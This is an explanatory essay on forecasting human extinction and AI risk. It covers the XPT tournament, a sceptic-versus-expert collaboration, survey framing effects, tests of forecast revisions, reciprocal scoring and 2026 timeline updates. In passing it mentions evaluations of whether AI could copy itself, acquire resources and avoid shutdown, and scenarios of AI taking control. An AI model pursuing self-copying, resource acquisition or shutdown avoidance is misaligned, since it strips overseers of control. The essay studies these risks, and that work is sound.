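Although Priya's forecasts are exactly right, even 445 cases may not settle the matter. There is a 64% chance that the cases include no disaster, in which case the results favour her by about 56 to 1. But there is a 29% chance that they include exactly one, and then the ratio is less than 6 to 1.

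The XPT's medians for extinction, 1% and 6%, are easier to tell apart. If 1% were correct, about 90 independent cases would be enough on average, but each case would have to be something like a separate humanity facing the same risk this century. There are fewer than 90 resolved questions (38), they overlap, and they are about other things. Small samples cause problems even for ordinary forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of AI and human forecasters for using only 30 questions.

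More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and some could be informative. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one. Many other questions will reveal less about who is right about 2100, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed about what would happen in the short run.

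### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out what the two sides disagreed about. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They also recruited 11 experts worried about AI, mostly recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in effective altruism.

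The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI could therefore displace humanity without causing a catastrophe under this definition, for example by taking control but leaving billions of people alive.

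Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. They debated online and in pairs by video, and the sceptics read arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how politicians or the public had responded to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

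Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched. Both sides knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone would be very hard and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. But people can summarise an argument accurately and still judge it unfairly. On Kunda's account, motivated people look for reasons to reject unwelcome arguments. The researchers had also chosen people with firm, opposing views, and the sceptics had already kept theirs through the XPT, so less committed participants might have moved further.

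Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts. The researchers selected 33 questions about events before 2030 from about 250 ideas and asked how the answers would change people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's forecast and a typical worried expert's from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

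This is partly because a person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who says 0.1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more. Sceptics could not, without contradicting themselves, expect the answer to any question to change their forecasts much.

Differences in long-run expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% probability that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, and the worried experts gave 40%. Severe harm included halving the population or making people very unhappy, so these fairly similar figures do not show that the two sides agreed about extinction. But when asked when AI would displace humans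 as the main force deciding what happens, the median worried expert said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

These answers limit what sceptics should conclude from having underestimated AI progress. Suppose a sceptic gives 90% to such powerful AI by 2100 and 0.12% to a catastrophe, which could happen only if the AI arrives. If the sceptic became certain that it would arrive by then, but didn't change their mind about what happens next, their forecast of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.13%. Expecting the AI earlier could raise the forecast more, since there would be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong. But the low forecast depends mainly on what the sceptic expects powerful AI to do and how they expect people to respond, and none of the XPT's AI results tested those expectations.

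The median worried expert gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%, so the difficulty of killing the last few survivors is not their main disagreement. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points behind these differences. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, others often die out, as large mammals did on most continents. Both sides were generalising from different parts of the past. Wishes or fears could influence which comparison a person finds natural, but so could training and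 experience, and the project did not separate these influences.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. This may reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Either way, people who follow their peers do not give independent estimates, so agreement among 11 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 people who forecast separately.

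## Detecting bias before the outcome is known

Forecasters' records on other questions have not shown whose forecasts of extinction to trust. But researchers can detect some biases from the forecasts alone. For example, a person may give different answers to two versions of the same question, or keep revising a forecast in a direction they could have foreseen. Researchers can also reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which gives them a reason to think hard even though nobody will be alive to score the original question.

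### Percentages and "1 in X"

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

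The first answer implies that humanity's extinction by 2100 is 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while the second implies that it is one-fiftieth as likely.

The follow-up changed both the response format and the information people had, so either could explain the drop. The format may matter because people mostly see percentages in election and weather forecasts, and "1 in X" in lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, so they would choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same faint worry. That fits the direction of the drop, but the finding concerns how people read numbers rather than how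 they produce them, and it seems very unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000.

The examples may matter because people's estimates tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. The examples could also correct an error by reminding people how small probabilities can get. But the examples may be hard to use. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures that have different denominators, and the participants had to make such comparisons.

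To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- percentages, with no examples
- percentages, with the rare events (so that lightning becomes 0.0003%)
- "1 in X", with no examples
- "1 in X", with the rare events

If only the examples matter, people who see them should give tiny answers even when they answer in percentages, and people who answer "1 in X" without them should say about 1 in 20. If only the format matters, the examples should make no difference. Both could contribute. For instance, if the format lowered answers a hundredfold and the examples lowered them another 7,500-fold, the combined drop would be 750,000-fold. A fifth group could see only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If this group gave much higher answers than people who saw the examples about lightning strikes and presidents, anchoring would be the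 likely reason.

Even this experiment would not show which answer is closer to the truth. To test accuracy, researchers could use both formats to ask about known rates of rare events, such as the share of Americans killed by lightning in a year. If people were more accurate with "1 in X", that would be some reason to prefer it for extinction too.

Nobody knows how much the format affects experts and superforecasters, who gave the XPT's much-quoted medians of 6% and 1%. Many of the experts had already thought the question through, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, so both groups should be harder to sway than the public. But the public's answers fell so far that a much smaller effect would still matter. A thousandfold drop, for example, would turn the superforecasters' 1% into 1 in 100,000. Superforecasters also differ in how they use small numbers. Excluding any answers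 of exactly zero, their highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since made better methods for low probabilities a research priority. Its research director, Ezra Karger, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). One possible method is to ask people first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then for a number within that range. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests letting forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where they could find out how often such events happen.

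### Fifty-fifty answers and questions about dates

People sometimes answer 50% to mean that they have no idea, as many Americans did when asked about their chances of living to 75. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, a study of older people in India, also found a cluster of answers at 50%, and more signs of this kind of uncertainty when the question covered a longer period. A question about extinction by 2100 covers a longer period than any of those and a much less familiar subject, so even more people may answer 50% because they have no idea.

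When most people think an event is unlikely, answers of 50% from people who have no idea push the average up. Suppose 90 people put the risk of extinction at 1% and ten others, who have no idea, say 50%. The mean is then 5.9%, although nobody gave that estimate, while the median is still 1%.

Some surveys explain the scale to prevent this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents before they answered that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. This should help people who misunderstand percentages, but someone who has no idea may still think 50% is the honest answer.

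The Indian study also found that 26% of respondents contradicted themselves by giving themselves a better chance of surviving for five years than for one. Researchers looking for the same error in extinction forecasts should separate questions about different dates, because people can easily make their answers consistent when the questions are side by side.

The wording of a question also affects experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The questions are equivalent, so a researcher who thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 should answer "2045" to one and "50%" to the other. But the two wordings produced different answers for every event in the survey, and in pilot studies too. Wording also mattered in the later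 survey that looked for wishful thinking.

The 2017 survey averaged the two sets of answers to deal with the discrepancy. This works if one wording makes dates too early and the other makes them too late by a similar amount. If both make them too late, the average will also be too late.

### Revisions that a forecaster can foresee

A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. This is why the sceptics who debated AI could not consistently expect any single answer to change their forecasts much. In symbols, if *p* is the probability a person gives to an event:

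*p* today = E[*p* later]

The right-hand side is the forecast the person expects to hold later, on average. Suppose Nadia puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10% and is waiting for a study of engineered viruses. She thinks the study has a 20% chance of being alarming, which would raise her forecast to 30%, and an 80% chance of being reassuring, which would lower it to 5%. The average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so her forecast is consistent. But if a reassuring study would leave her forecast at 10%, the average is 14%, and her forecast should already be 14%.

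Carlsmith applies this reasoning to AI in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), arguing that people who expect to worry more once they see powerful AI up close should worry more now. Suppose Omar's forecast is 5%. He thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will be doing most scientific research within ten years, and he expects that his forecast would then be 15%. His forecast today should be at least 13.5% (90% of 15%), even if it would otherwise drop to zero.

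Omar can reject this conclusion if he distrusts his later self. He may think that seeing such machines would frighten him into exaggerating the danger, just as someone can predict that they will feel safe to drive after four drinks without believing now that they would be safe. So the mismatch shows that either his present forecast or the one he expects to make is flawed, but it does not show which.

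The rule also allows a forecaster to know which way the next revision will probably go. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. If three weeks remain and the chance of a gaffe is 50% each week, his chance of winning is 12.5%. It rises to 25% after one week without a gaffe, 50% after two, and 100% after three. An observer who reports these figures raises the forecast three times in a row without error, because each week a gaffe could have reduced it to zero.

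People can only observe how extinction forecasts change while extinction hasn't happened. Someone who spreads a 10% risk evenly over the next 100 years should lower it to about 5% after 50 years without extinction. The possible jump to 100% balances this decline, but nobody would be left to record it. A researcher who averaged rational forecasters' revisions over decades would therefore find a downward drift. Over a single year the expected fall is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the drift matters little in studies that last a few years.

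### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A forecaster can also revise too much or too little, whatever the direction. Augenblick and Rabin's test for this rests on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They define two quantities:

- **Uncertainty** is *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%.
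- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in *p*.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For example, someone who wins a prize if two coins both land heads starts with a 25% chance, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty because the two tosses remove all of it.

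Real forecasters change their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin analysed nearly 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who overdid it in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too, so this seems to be a personal habit. Careless reporting could produce the same pattern, but only if the errors were implausibly large. However, the forecasters weren't paid for accuracy, and prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much.

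Augenblick and Rabin also simulated forecasters with known errors to see how often their test would detect those errors. They compared it with a simpler test of whether revisions average zero. The table shows how often each test detected the error in sets of 100 series of forecasts. Each test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

| Error | Movement test | Average-revision test |
|---|---|---|
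| Overreacting to new evidence | 62% | 3% |
| Underreacting to new evidence | 63% | 8% |
| Giving too little weight to one's earlier belief | 70% | 3% |
| Giving too much weight to one's earlier belief | 100% | 10% |
| Starting at 60% when 50% is right | 6% | 52% |

Most of the biases that might affect forecasts of extinction would make people start from the wrong probability. If people put the risk too low because the thought of extinction is unbearable, the movement test won't detect the bias. The average-revision test could, because evidence would tend to push their forecasts up over time, but only if they respond to it. Someone who says 0.1% every year and dismisses every warning passes both tests, because their forecasts show no movement, no reduction in uncertainty and no average revision.

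Irrational revisions are also hard to detect when probabilities are low. A swing from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold change of opinion, but it adds only 0.00008 to movement. By the simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's limits, a person who started at 0.1% would have to make such a swing, up or down, about 250 times before anyone could say with 95% confidence that their revisions were irrational. Even someone who alternated between 10% and 20% would have to switch more than 160 times to meet the same standard.

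### The shortened AI timelines of November 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the new forecasts from the AI Futures Project. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

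Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the automation of coding earlier, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. The November revision was the third in the same direction, so a critic might say that the forecasters should have anticipated it.

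But in December 2025 the project had moved its dates several years later, so three of its last four revisions went in the same direction. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, at least three out of four would go in the same direction about 62% of the time. The evidence between revisions was also mixed. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress once considered plausible for that year had not appeared. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A forecaster who followed this evidence had reasons to move their dates both earlier and later.

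The figure of less than 4% is also evidence against the claim that the revision was foreseeable. If the model represented what they believed, the METR estimate surprised them, and a large surprise justifies a large revision. The model may still be biased towards slow progress. A single event this unlikely under the model cannot establish that bias, but a series of them, all in the direction of faster progress, would.

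Many people revising their forecasts at once is not much evidence that the revisions are sound. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects new forecasts from several prominent commentators, including Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. They were reacting to the same METR report, so if METR's estimate is wrong, many of them will have made the same mistake.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This pattern alone does not settle whether forecasters changed their forecasts too much, because people can disagree about how strong the evidence was. For example, METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.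 Someone who thinks such an estimate is strong evidence should suspect that the forecasters changed their forecasts too little, and someone who thinks it is weak should suspect that they changed them too much.

The rule about foreseeable revisions also does not apply to the dates themselves, because most published dates are medians. Suppose Ingrid gives a 40% chance that a certain kind of AI arrives in 2028 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2050. Her median is 2050. She expects a test result that has a 60% chance of raising the 2028 figure to 60% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 10%. The expected 2028 figure is still 40%, so she is consistent. Yet her median has a 60% chance of moving to 2028 and no chance of moving past 2050.

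A proper test would therefore use the probability of an event by a fixed date, such as the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Researchers would have to collect these probabilities from many forecasters every few months, on several questions that do not all depend on the speed of AI progress. If forecasters kept revising in the same direction on average, that would be evidence of bias in forecasts of when AI will arrive, but not in forecasts of extinction.

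### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to improve forecasts as people make them, whereas tests of revisions look for errors in forecasts already made. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing accurate forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters can then be paid without waiting until 2100, which is why the XPT's organisers used a version of the method for their long-range questions.

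Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can produce careless forecasts as well as careful ones. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* likewise argues that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

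In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, as measured by Brier scores, and another that prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which accounted for how people expressed their uncertainty, the accuracy group did slightly better than the panel-matching group.

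This shows that people try about as hard to match good forecasters as to match reality. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes on questions whose answers would be known in a few weeks, so the forecasts people tried to match were tied to the facts. With extinction, each team would be trying to match the other, and neither would have answers to learn from.

Karger and colleagues' other study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody could check most of these predictions, because the country did not adopt each policy in turn. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in very similar order (a correlation of 0.83). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents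 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

The teams had also forecast total deaths without any change in policy, which researchers could check. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Although the two teams were careful and agreed closely about the policies, their combined forecasts of deaths were far too low.

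### Errors that everyone shares

Reciprocal scoring cannot detect a bias that both teams share. Karger and colleagues justify the method with a mathematical model in which each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth. Individual signals may be too high or too low, but they average out to the right answer. If every signal is instead too low by the same amount, the forecasters agree just as closely and earn just as much, so their agreement looks like evidence of accuracy.

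The method can penalise someone who notices the bias. Suppose Elena sees that the evidence supports a 5% risk of extinction, but she expects the other team's median to be 1%. In the model, a forecaster's answer is a weighted average of what they think is true and what they expect others to say. If Elena cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will write 3%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will write 1.4%.

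Karger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias in a team with a strong record, and that if Elena has found an obscure but important article, someone else probably has too. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. These replies do not help much with extinction, because the strong records are for short-range questions and a larger team does not help if all its members find the same thought unbearable or use the same misleading comparison.

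Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Two panels of superforecasters asked to predict each other's forecasts would probably have done well, even though both would have underestimated progress.

In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend treating such measures cautiously, as imperfect substitutes for accuracy. They suggest having forecasters both answer a question and predict the other team's answer. When the question resolves soon, researchers can check whether people who predict the other team well also predict events well. This check would reveal a shared bias that also affects short-range questions, but not one that appears only when people think about the end of humanity.

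Choosing teams with opposite views would not solve the problem either. The sceptics and worried experts who debated AI for the Forecasting Research Institute could already list each other's best arguments. A sceptic paid to predict the worried experts' median would write something near 20% while still believing 0.1%, so the score would measure how well the sceptic knew the other side's views.
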